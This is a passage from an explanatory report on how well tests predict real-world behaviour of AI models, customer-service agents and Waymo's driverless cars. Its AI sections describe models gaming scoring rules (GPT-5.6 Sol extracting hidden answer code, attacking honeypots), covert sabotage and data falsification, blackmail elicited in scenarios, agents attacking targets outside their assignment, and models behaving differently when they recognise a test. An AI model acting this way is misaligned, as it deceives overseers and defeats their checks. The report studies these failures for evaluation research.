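The results also depend on who uses the model. In the randomized trial *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for students without one. Medical students may know which symptoms to mention and which suggestions to doubt. The trial had only 68 participants, but it is a good reason not to assume that all users will do as badly as the public did.

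### Replaying real conversations

Instead of inventing users, a developer who already has a popular chatbot can reuse what real users wrote. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this to forecast the behavior of a new model:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
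2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has tracked before.
4. Use a language model as a grader to count how often each known kind occurs. This share is the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare.

The researchers, all at OpenAI, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehavior, such as hateful content and lying about the results of a tool. All were rare. Presenting made-up facts as true was the most common with GPT-5.4, occurring in 322 of every 100,000 replies, and the rarest category occurred in about two. The model therefore avoided each kind of misbehavior in more than 99 percent of replies, and the forecasts concerned the small remainder.

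Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three releases), the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. That is a good result for such rare behavior, and much better than the result with simulated patients.

The correlation makes the method look more informative than it is, because some categories are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 between the simulation's forecasts and what happened. Using the old model's rates as the forecast gives about 0.87.

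The simulation was more useful for predicting whether a behavior would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's usual safety tests, which consist of prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Among the 13 cases in which a rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92 percent) and the usual tests in seven (54 percent). Three of the five cases that account for the difference concerned extremist content. The usual tests had not elicited such content from either the old model or the new one, so those tests predicted no change. When the researchers included smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual tests in 16.

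For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer to the actual rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better than that of assuming nothing would change (p = 0.66). It did better in categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, where it was closer in eight of 11. Developers can't use this to decide when to simulate, because nobody knows before the release which rates will change.

The GPT-5.4 test was also slightly less strict than a true forecast. Williams and colleagues registered their first predictions before the release. Once the model was in use, they improved the simulation and revised the predictions, but they had not yet looked at the results.

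The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The old model's rate of 11 per 100,000 would have been a more accurate forecast.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers split them much as the warehouse equation does. They had GPT-5.4 continue its own users' conversations, so that any difference from its real behavior had to come from the simulation. They then had it continue the old model's conversations to measure the effect of a different mix of chats. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation, which did not run the model and its tools exactly as ChatGPT does. Without that problem, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

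Replaying real conversations also makes a test harder to recognize. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labeled 98.9 to 100 percent of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It labeled only 5.38 percent of real conversations as tests, and a similar share of replayed ones. A model that recognizes a test won't necessarily behave differently, but replaying real conversations gives developers less reason to worry that it will.

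The method provides little information about the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of one million would probably miss. They suggest a form of importance sampling, but old conversations may not contain the situations in which a new ability becomes dangerous.

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because their actions change files and other systems. For coding agents, the researchers had a second language model imitate the tools. When the second model had access to the original session, the code and past tool results, another model could no longer distinguish the simulated sessions from real ones. People outside OpenAI don't have access to its conversations. The average error was 2.44-fold with the public WildChat collection, compared with 1.75-fold with OpenAI's conversations.

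### Simulated customers at a bank

A company can also use simulated users just to choose which versions to test on real users. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank does this with an agent that helps customers in Brazil with their cards. A simulator called Snowglobe plays the customers and makes up the results of the agent's tool calls. Two of the 16 authors work for Guardrails AI, the company that sells Snowglobe, and most of the others work for Nubank.

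The researchers first checked the simulator against four versions of the agent that had already served customers. For each version, a language model graded 1,000 real and 250 simulated conversations on five criteria:

| Version | Simulated failure score | Real failure score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.1% | 40.8% |
| 2 | 55.6% | 43.7% |
| 3 | 33.8% | 36.3% |
| 4 | 30.3% | 29.7% |

The simulator ranked the best and worst of the four versions correctly but swapped the middle two. The correlation is 0.74, which is weak evidence with only four versions, because unrelated, normally distributed scores would reach that value about one time in eight. A simpler simulator, made by prompting a language model to play the customer, did much worse and ranked the best version last.

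The simulated customers were not very realistic. They typically wrote 111 words per conversation, compared with 19 for real customers, and Nubank's experts correctly identified 70 percent of the simulated conversations.

Nubank then used the simulator to develop a new agent that could handle more kinds of request. In a live A/B test, which randomly assigned customers to the old or new agent, the share of sessions resolved without a request for human help was 4.9 percentage points higher with the new agent. Customer satisfaction also rose sharply. These gains can't all be attributed to simulation, because the new agent differed from the old one in many ways.

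For a second test, the researchers ran more than 16,000 simulated conversations with 29 configurations of other language models. The configuration they chose failed a check on retrieving information 35.2 percent of the time, versus 2.4 percent for the existing model, so they improved its instructions before trying it on customers. In the live test, it raised the share of sessions resolved without human help by 8.8 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction.

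Both live tests involved only candidates that had passed the simulation, so nobody knows how many of the rejected ones would have done well with customers. The simulation also did not test the bank's back-end systems, because it replaced any tool that could change a customer's records. An agent could pass every simulated conversation and still fail when a real system responded slowly or recorded a request twice.

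### Which decisions the tests supported

Nubank used its simulator to decide what to test next, and used live tests to decide what to deploy. An inaccurate simulator can be good enough for this if mistakes do little harm. When a bad version gets through, some customers have a frustrating conversation before the bank withdraws it. The same approach would be unacceptable for a chatbot whose first serious mistake could kill someone.

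If a forecast from OpenAI's replayed conversations shows a known kind of misbehavior becoming much more common, the developer can delay the model or add a safeguard before release. But the forecast can be 21 times too low, so it can't show that a dangerous behavior is below a strict limit.

A health service could not have used the simulated patients to predict how many users its chatbot would help, or which medical conditions they would struggle with. Bean and colleagues recommend testing with real users before deployment, starting with written scenarios, where a wrong answer harms nobody, and moving to more realistic settings only if those tests go well.

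## Can a system pass its tests without being reliable?

Even a test with the right mix of tasks and realistic users can give a misleading score. The system may pass without doing the task, or it may do the task only because it recognizes the test.

### Scoring without doing the job

Suppose the warehouse simulator counts a job as a success when the scale under the crate registers the item's weight. A robot that learns to press on the scale with its gripper will pass without packing anything. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting the scoring rule instead of doing the task. (The robot that relied on red labels, an example of shortcut learning, did at least pack the items in its test.)

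Say the robot passes 990 of 1,000 simulated jobs, and the recordings show that it pressed on the scale in 40 of them. The success rate then depends on what the owner does with those 40 jobs:

| Treatment of the 40 jobs | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 990 / 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Leave them out | 950 / 960 | 99.0% |
| Count them as failures | 950 / 1,000 | 95.0% |

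Leaving out the jobs in which the robot pressed on the scale assumes that it would have done them as well as the others, which is too generous if it cheats mainly when an item is hard to pick up. Counting them as failures may be too harsh, because the robot might have packed some of the items properly if it had been unable to cheat. To find out, the owner has to fix the scoring rule and run the jobs again.

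METR had the same problem in June 2026 when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Its estimate of the model's 50 percent time horizon depended heavily on how it scored those attempts:

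| Treatment of detected cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond what the task set can measure reliably. METR concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals, based on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and the long-term trend.

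METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. A cheating rate, like a success rate, therefore describes a model in a particular test.

Testers sometimes plant a forbidden shortcut, called a honeypot, to see whether a model will take it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report, describes a honeypot placed beside very difficult cybersecurity problems. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4 percent of attempts at the highest reasoning setting, while GPT-6 Astra, a later model, never did. OpenAI warns that this doesn't show Astra would respect every boundary in real use, since the test covers only two planted targets in unusual conditions. A model might also avoid a honeypot because it recognizes it as one.

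### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-documented case of a product that worked as required only during tests. The company sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that detected an emissions test and turned on the full emissions controls only while the test lasted. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the vehicles met the standards in the laboratory, but on the road, models with the smaller engine emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and models with the larger engine up to nine times. In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

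The laboratory measurements were correct, because Volkswagen's cars ran cleanly during the test. More tests of the same kind, or better instruments, would have given the same result. A week after it first accused Volkswagen of using defeat devices, the EPA announced it would start screening for them.

Volkswagen designed its software to behave differently in emissions tests than on the road. A language model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, because developers train it partly on tasks that resemble tests and reward it for how it behaves on them.

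### How often models recognize tests

In OpenAI's study of replayed conversations, GPT-5.2 showed evaluation awareness by correctly labeling almost all transcripts of conventional tests as tests. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found the same ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Those findings show that models can identify a test, but not how often they do so while taking one. The simplest way to measure that is to search a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for remarks about a test. Apollo Research and OpenAI used this method in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to avoid covert actions, such as lying or secretly sabotaging their work, and then tested them in 26 evaluations that differed from the training.

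| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after | Remarks about a test before | Remarks about a test after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

After training, both models avoided covert actions more than 99 percent of the time. But they also mentioned being tested more often, and experiments with o3 showed that reasoning about being tested made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore be limited to tests that the models recognize.

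The recorded remarks can't explain most of the improvement, though. Even if o3 would have acted covertly in every case where it mentioned a test, its rate after training would have been at most 4.9 percent, still far below the original 13 percent. Awareness of being tested that the models didn't express could explain more of it.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can also rise without any safety training. Apollo Research compared an early and a late version of a model from an OpenAI training run that was meant only to improve capabilities. The share of samples that mentioned a test rose from 2.0 percent in the early version to 20.6 percent in the late one.

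Searching a model's chain of thought for signs that it recognizes a test misses whatever the model leaves out. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that this model can often distinguish a test from real use without saying so. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic thinks its models may recognize tests more consistently than researchers believe. OpenAI found that Astra controls the content of its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol does, so counting Astra's remarks about being tested may miss even more.

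Researchers can also look for awareness inside a model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Comparing activations from real conversations with those from test questions gives a direction that separates the two. Researchers can then add a vector c, which points in that direction, to the activations while the model runs:

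New activation = old activation + α × c

In this method, called steering, a positive strength α makes the model treat a situation more like a test, and a negative α makes it treat the situation less like one. Researchers can run the same test with the model more or less aware that it is being tested and compare the results, although steering may also change other things about the model.

### What a clean record is worth

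Suppose an assessor considers only two possibilities. A reliable model passes every test. A test-dependent model passes every test it recognizes but fails some of the others. Bayes' rule says how test results should change the odds that the model is the reliable one:

Odds after the tests = odds before × P(results if reliable) / P(results if test-dependent)

If a test-dependent model recognizes every test, it is as certain to produce a clean record as a reliable model is. A clean record then doesn't change the odds between the two, however many tests it includes. Volkswagen's cars passed laboratory emissions tests this way, by detecting the test and lowering their emissions during it.

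Now let u be the share of tests that the test-dependent model doesn't recognize, and d its failure rate on those. It fails a random test with probability u × d, so n independent passes multiply the odds by:

1 / (1 − u × d)ⁿ

If 5 percent of tests go unrecognized and the test-dependent model fails 10 percent of those, it fails one test in 200. Its chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.67 percent. A clean record therefore favors the reliable model by about 150 to 1. The table shows how quickly this evidence weakens as the model gets better at recognizing tests, for an assessor who starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that the model is test-dependent:

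| Share of tests unrecognized, u | How far 1,000 clean passes favor the reliable model | Remaining chance that the model is test-dependent |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 150 to 1 | 0.07% |
| 1% | 2.7 to 1 | 3.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.1 to 1 | 9.1% |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 10% |

Making tests harder to recognize can be far more useful than running more of them. If half of the tests went unrecognized, 100 clean passes would favor the reliable model by about 170 to 1. That is slightly stronger evidence than 1,000 clean passes would provide if 5 percent of the tests went unrecognized.

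These figures assume that the model recognizes or misses each test independently. Suppose instead that the 1,000 trials are 50 scenarios run 20 times each, and that the model either recognizes a scenario every time or never does. If it still misses 5 percent of scenarios and fails 10 percent of the runs in those, a clean record favors the reliable model by only about 9 to 1. If the model fails to recognize only routine requests, on which it would behave well anyway, d is close to zero and passing those tests is almost no evidence of reliability.

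A score of 99 percent can be ambiguous for the same reason. A model that fails 1 percent of all tasks, whether or not it recognizes a test, will average 99 percent. A model that recognizes nine tests in ten, passes those, and fails 10 percent of the rest will average the same. If the second model never mistakes real work for a test, it will fail 10 percent of its real tasks. An assessor could tell the two apart by checking whether the failures come only from unrecognized tests, but that requires a good measure of recognition.

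### Does recognition change behavior?

The test-dependent model is an extreme case. A real model that detects a test may behave as it otherwise would, or worse.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares six OpenAI models' behavior in a safety test with their behavior in similar situations in real use. An agent passes the test if it doesn't try to get around an obstacle, such as a message denying it access. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models mentioned a test in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of the test cases. But all six did 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points worse in the test than in real use.

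This is probably because many models misidentified what the test measured. A model succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when it correctly inferred that it should respect warnings, but 22.8 percent of the time when it took the test to be about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its material. In the latter case, it presumably treated the warning as one of those instructions.

An experiment by Hsu and Arnesen supports this explanation. Telling a model it was in an evaluation made no significant difference to its success rate, while telling it the correct or an incorrect objective moved the rate substantially up or down. The test cases matched the real ones only roughly, and six models from one company are a small sample. The test was still of some use, since OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models with better scores on it also tended to do better in real use.

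Steering experiments give mixed results too. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), suppressing a 49-billion-parameter Nvidia model's awareness of being tested barely changed its self-preservation score, so awareness had probably not been distorting the original result. Increasing awareness lowered the score from 56.7 to 39.9 percent. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that suppressing awareness made the model more willing to cooperate with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. Even with awareness suppressed, the model showed misaligned behavior less often than two earlier Anthropic models did without steering.

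Some evidence suggests that the effect is growing. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a honeypot test on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and its successor, Fable 5.2, both often cheated. When a line added to the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, Fable 5.1's cheating rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent, but Fable 5.2's fell from 34 to 7 percent. Fable 5.2 also rarely cheated on most of the other honeypots, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring rule. The work took a few days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

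Anthropic had a judge model examine evidence from inside Claude Mythos 5.2 during simulated audits. In 43 percent of transcripts, the judge connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice Mythos made, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says almost nothing about the direction or size of the effect. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether the audits make the model look better or worse than it is.

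OpenAI tried to check whether awareness of being tested explained Astra's improvement. It had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue 54,218 tasks from its employees' coding sessions, with simulated tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior, 53 percent fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 73. Astra also mentioned a test in 9.6 percent of the tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tasks where neither model mentioned a test, Astra received about 57 percent fewer flags. The awareness Astra expressed therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though unexpressed awareness still might.

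Apollo Research, whose tests of the same model appear in OpenAI's system card, was more cautious about its results. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, a success rate of 99.83 percent. But across all of Apollo's tests, 41.1 percent of samples mentioned an evaluation at one reasoning setting, and 50.6 percent did at the highest. Given this awareness and only three days of testing, Apollo said the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

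By the Bayesian calculation, thousands of passes would be strong evidence of reliability if the model really failed to recognize half of the tests. But a model that doesn't mention a test may still have recognized it, and 10,000 runs of one research task are far from equivalent to 10,000 independent tests.

A broader objection is that the evidence for strategic behavior comes largely from artificial situations. Apollo Research put models in situations where covert actions would help them achieve a goal. In one, o3 read that it would not be deployed if it was found to be underperforming on purpose, and then had to grade a record of itself doing so. It sometimes answered honestly only because it inferred that the situation was a test. But the models often misjudged a test's purpose, and Apollo found no evidence that they were pursuing long-term goals of their own. Anthropic has also elicited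 blackmail from models in invented scenarios, and describes its case studies as a way to make abstract threats concrete.

This is a good objection to treating the rates from such studies as forecasts. Like red teaming, the studies show that a behavior can occur but don't measure how common it is. OpenAI attributes most of the misbehavior it sees in coding agents to overeagerness and to reading the user's instructions too permissively, neither of which requires a plan to deceive a tester.

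But a system can pass its tests and then do worse in deployment without any strategy. Volkswagen's software had no goals of its own, yet it lowered emissions during tests and let them rise on the road. A model that has merely learned to be more careful when a prompt looks like an exam would show the same gap between testing and use.

Less visible misbehavior is therefore not always a good sign. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so overtly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If a future model showed far fewer problems, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection.

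### When a test is not isolated

A simulated test of a software agent is harmless only if the agent can't reach real systems from inside the test. In 2026, agents under test reached real systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI afterwards paused some training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and monitoring. Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

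An owner therefore can't assume that a trial is harmless because its designers call it a simulation. If a warehouse agent can order stock, a test order might reach a real supplier. Somebody has to check that the test system is isolated from real ones before running the trials.

When isolation fails, evaluation awareness also creates a new danger, because a model may mistake a real system for part of a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a fully simulated environment, and the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in two of 500. Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation.

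If Astra attacks only when it correctly recognizes a simulation, these results exaggerate the danger in real use. AISI doesn't yet know if this is true. It notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting outside their assignments.

Models may fairly often mistake ordinary work for a test. The six models that Hsu and Arnesen studied mentioned a test in 4.6 to 23.5 percent of the comparable real cases. If a model is less careful when it thinks nothing is at stake, its failures in those cases will have real consequences. Anthropic addresses this by asking its Claude models, in instructions that cheema quotes, to behave consistently whether or not they think they are being tested, as though the consequences may be real.

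## What has the record of driverless cars shown?

Simulated and real performance are easiest to compare in driving, because developers have simulated billions of miles and American regulators require them to report crashes on public roads. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that leads the driverless taxi business. By February 2026, its software had driven billions of miles in simulation and a little over 200 million on real roads, according to Ars Technica's *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars* (2026).

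### How developers simulate driving

The simplest form of simulation is to replay a recording. If a car has recorded a van pulling out in front of it, developers can put new software into the same scene and see whether it brakes in time. The replay is realistic only while the new software drives much as the old software did. If the new software brakes harder, the car behind may hit the test car, because it only repeats its recorded movements and doesn't slow down as a real driver would.

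Developers also alter recorded scenes, for example by making the van pull out later. This can expose failures that have never happened on the road but, like red teaming, it doesn't show how common they are. *TeraSim* (2025) criticizes simulators that rely on predefined cases for the same reason. The accelerated tests described earlier avoid this problem.

Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

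This is good evidence that the software avoids mistakes that kill people. But every scene in the test ended in a fatal crash when people were driving, so the software could only match them or do better. A driverless car may also crash in situations that people handle easily, and no reconstruction of human crashes includes those. If people have 100 crashes, and the software avoids 90 of them but causes 30 new ones, the reconstructions show a 90 percent reduction when the real one is 60 percent. (These numbers are invented.)

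The newest simulation method generates the scene. Waymo's world model, introduced in February 2026, produces camera images and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. In one demonstration, the car evades a vehicle coming the wrong way, in a scene that starts with a real event and continues with generated images. A company spokeswoman told Transport Topics (2026) that older simulators are "constrained by the on-road data they collect", while the new one can create situations the fleet has never observed. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* lists flooded streets among the examples.

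### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance:

| Worst outcome of the crash | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
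| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

(The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals come from the standard Poisson method for rare events and treat the human rates as exact, so they leave out any error in the benchmark.)

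The comparison includes every crash in which a moving Waymo car made contact, regardless of fault. The human figures come from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties. They cover only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways. Human crash rates vary widely within a city, so Waymo reweights them to match where its own cars drive.

The size of the reduction depends heavily on how often human drivers crash in the same place. Waymo's cars had slightly more injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco than in Phoenix (0.67 against 0.56). But the reduction was 90 percent in San Francisco and only 71 percent in Phoenix, because human drivers have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

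Waymo has to report even minor contact, while people often don't report their crashes. By a federal estimate, 32 percent of injury crashes involving human drivers are never reported to the police, and Waymo raises the injury benchmark to allow for this. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent. Waymo doesn't correct the other two benchmarks, which probably makes human drivers look a little better than they are.

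Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed papers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes two of them. One found 80 percent fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, and the other, covering 56.7 million miles, found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The pattern is the same in the latest data, in which Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes of that kind where human drivers would have had 404. The improvement in front-to-rear crashes was much smaller, 88 compared with 169. Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault, so these figures don't show how often a person drove into the back of one of its cars.

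Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on police records. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo found that Waymo's cars had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles than human drivers in general. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the reductions were still 86 and 90 percent in comparison with people driving recent models, which matters because part of the difference could have come from Waymo's cars being new.

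Deaths remain too rare for a firm conclusion, and Waymo doesn't report them separately for that reason. At the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 271 million miles of human driving would lead to about three deaths. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 20 percent chance of at most one death over that distance, so a record that good would be weak evidence that the fleet was safer. A death that involves a Waymo car may also have little to do with how the car drove. In Dallas in August 2026, a car hit a man and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

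### Is the comparison fair?

*Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. The smallest count, serious-injury crashes, has a gap because Waymo relies on police reports to classify these injuries and marks the severity as unknown if it can't get a report in time. Three additional serious-injury crashes would lower the reduction from 95 to 90 percent.

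*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) accepts that a crash rate per mile is stronger evidence than a count of crashes, but argues that a comparison with human drivers is valid only if they faced similar roads, places and conditions. Waymo uses local records and adjusts for location, which accounts for many of these differences, but not all. People crash more late at night, for example, and Waymo can't adjust for this because the human mileage data are annual averages.

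Another objection is that "average human drivers" include drunk and distracted ones, so a car could beat the average and still drive worse than a careful person. Waymo replies that it aims to measure the change from the way people drive now, and that nobody records how many miles sober drivers cover. It does compare its cars with an attentive, unimpaired driver in some simulations.

Waymo's cars also drive some of their miles empty, which can lower their injury count. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and the reduction in airbag crashes is about the same as the reduction in injury crashes.

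These objections make the exact percentages doubtful, but they are unlikely to overturn the result. The estimated human injury rate would have to be about 5.6 times too high for Waymo's advantage to disappear. A more serious limitation is that the comparison covers only collisions on surface streets, so it excludes freeway driving and incidents such as a car passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

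### School buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped and then drove on too early. The company explained the cause in a recall filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety at the federal level.

According to that filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's software already included a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. An August 20 release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. Using the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting behind a school bus was in the way, and moved it. Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on September 22. According to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models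 after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), the Austin school district counted 19 incidents, including one in which a student was reportedly still crossing the road. None of the cars hit anyone.

Stopped school buses are common, and any developer could include them in its tests. Waymo says it evaluates every new release before deploying it, so its tests apparently missed the fault in this one. The filing doesn't describe those tests, so it's unclear whether they left out this kind of encounter or included it and failed to reproduce the fault.

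The size of the fleet helped to reveal the problem. Waymo was driving about two million miles a week in mid-2025, according to School Transportation News. Police issued 12 citations in about seven weeks, or roughly one for every 1.2 million miles. Most of those miles had no school bus in them, and children's safety depends on how often the cars fail when they meet a stopped bus. If the cars met 1,200 stopped buses in that time, 12 violations would be a failure rate of 1 percent, and if they met 120, it would be 10 percent. The filing doesn't give the number of encounters, so nobody can calculate the actual rate.

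Waymo wrote a fix, validated it and finished installing it on November 17, 2025. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the cars were now better than human drivers in this respect. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations had happened after it was installed. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. If the inquiry, which is still open, confirms that the fix was inadequate, Waymo will have validated a faulty repair as well as a faulty release.

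### Freeways

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Its staff already knew that unusual situations would be different on freeways. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov calling freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master". It also reports that engineering director Pierre Kreitmann named construction and police activity among the differences.

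NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 cases from April and May 2026 in which driverless cars entered construction zones. In Phoenix, one car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones. In the San Francisco area, seven cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction on May 18. The software had either failed to recognize the zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

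Twelve of the 13 cases happened on two days. All the cars run much the same software, so one closure can confuse several of them.

Waymo stopped freeway driving, began updating the software on June 16 and returned to freeways on June 25. Its cars were involved in 11 more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 9, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The department said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). Waymo then suspended freeway service across the country and issued another recall. It reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes.

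In one of the incidents behind the ban, a Waymo car tried to get past a police car that was conducting a traffic break, weaving slowly across every lane to hold back the vehicles behind it. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls being baffled by a traffic break at first but slowing down and staying behind the police anyway.

Waymo had foreseen the danger of construction zones and twice thought it had dealt with the problem, first when it opened the freeway service and again in June. Its tests may not have included a traffic break. In both cases, the cars' excellent record on surface streets was a poor guide to how they would behave on freeways, as one would expect after a distribution shift.

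### Floods, hand signals and a child in the road

The flood recall is easier to classify, because the car's sensors worked but its software responded wrongly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that came to a flooded stretch of a 40-mile-an-hour road on April 20, 2026. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in.

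Two months earlier, Waymo had shown that its world model could generate flooded streets, but that doesn't mean it had tested this decision on a faster road or that the generated water behaved like real water. Simulating a situation helps only if developers test the right version of it and recognize a wrong response. Waymo's first remedy was to use weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood, rather than to improve their driving.

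In another case, on May 8, 2026, a Waymo car stopped when an officer directing traffic by hand signaled it to. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, and the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies. A simulation in which the officer stays visible would not expose this fault.

Other faults became apparent mainly because the fleet drove so much. KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes* (2025) reports that Waymo's cars had 16 minor collisions with gates, chains and similar objects between 2022 and 2024. The fleet had only a few of these collisions a year, so a short road test would probably have found none.

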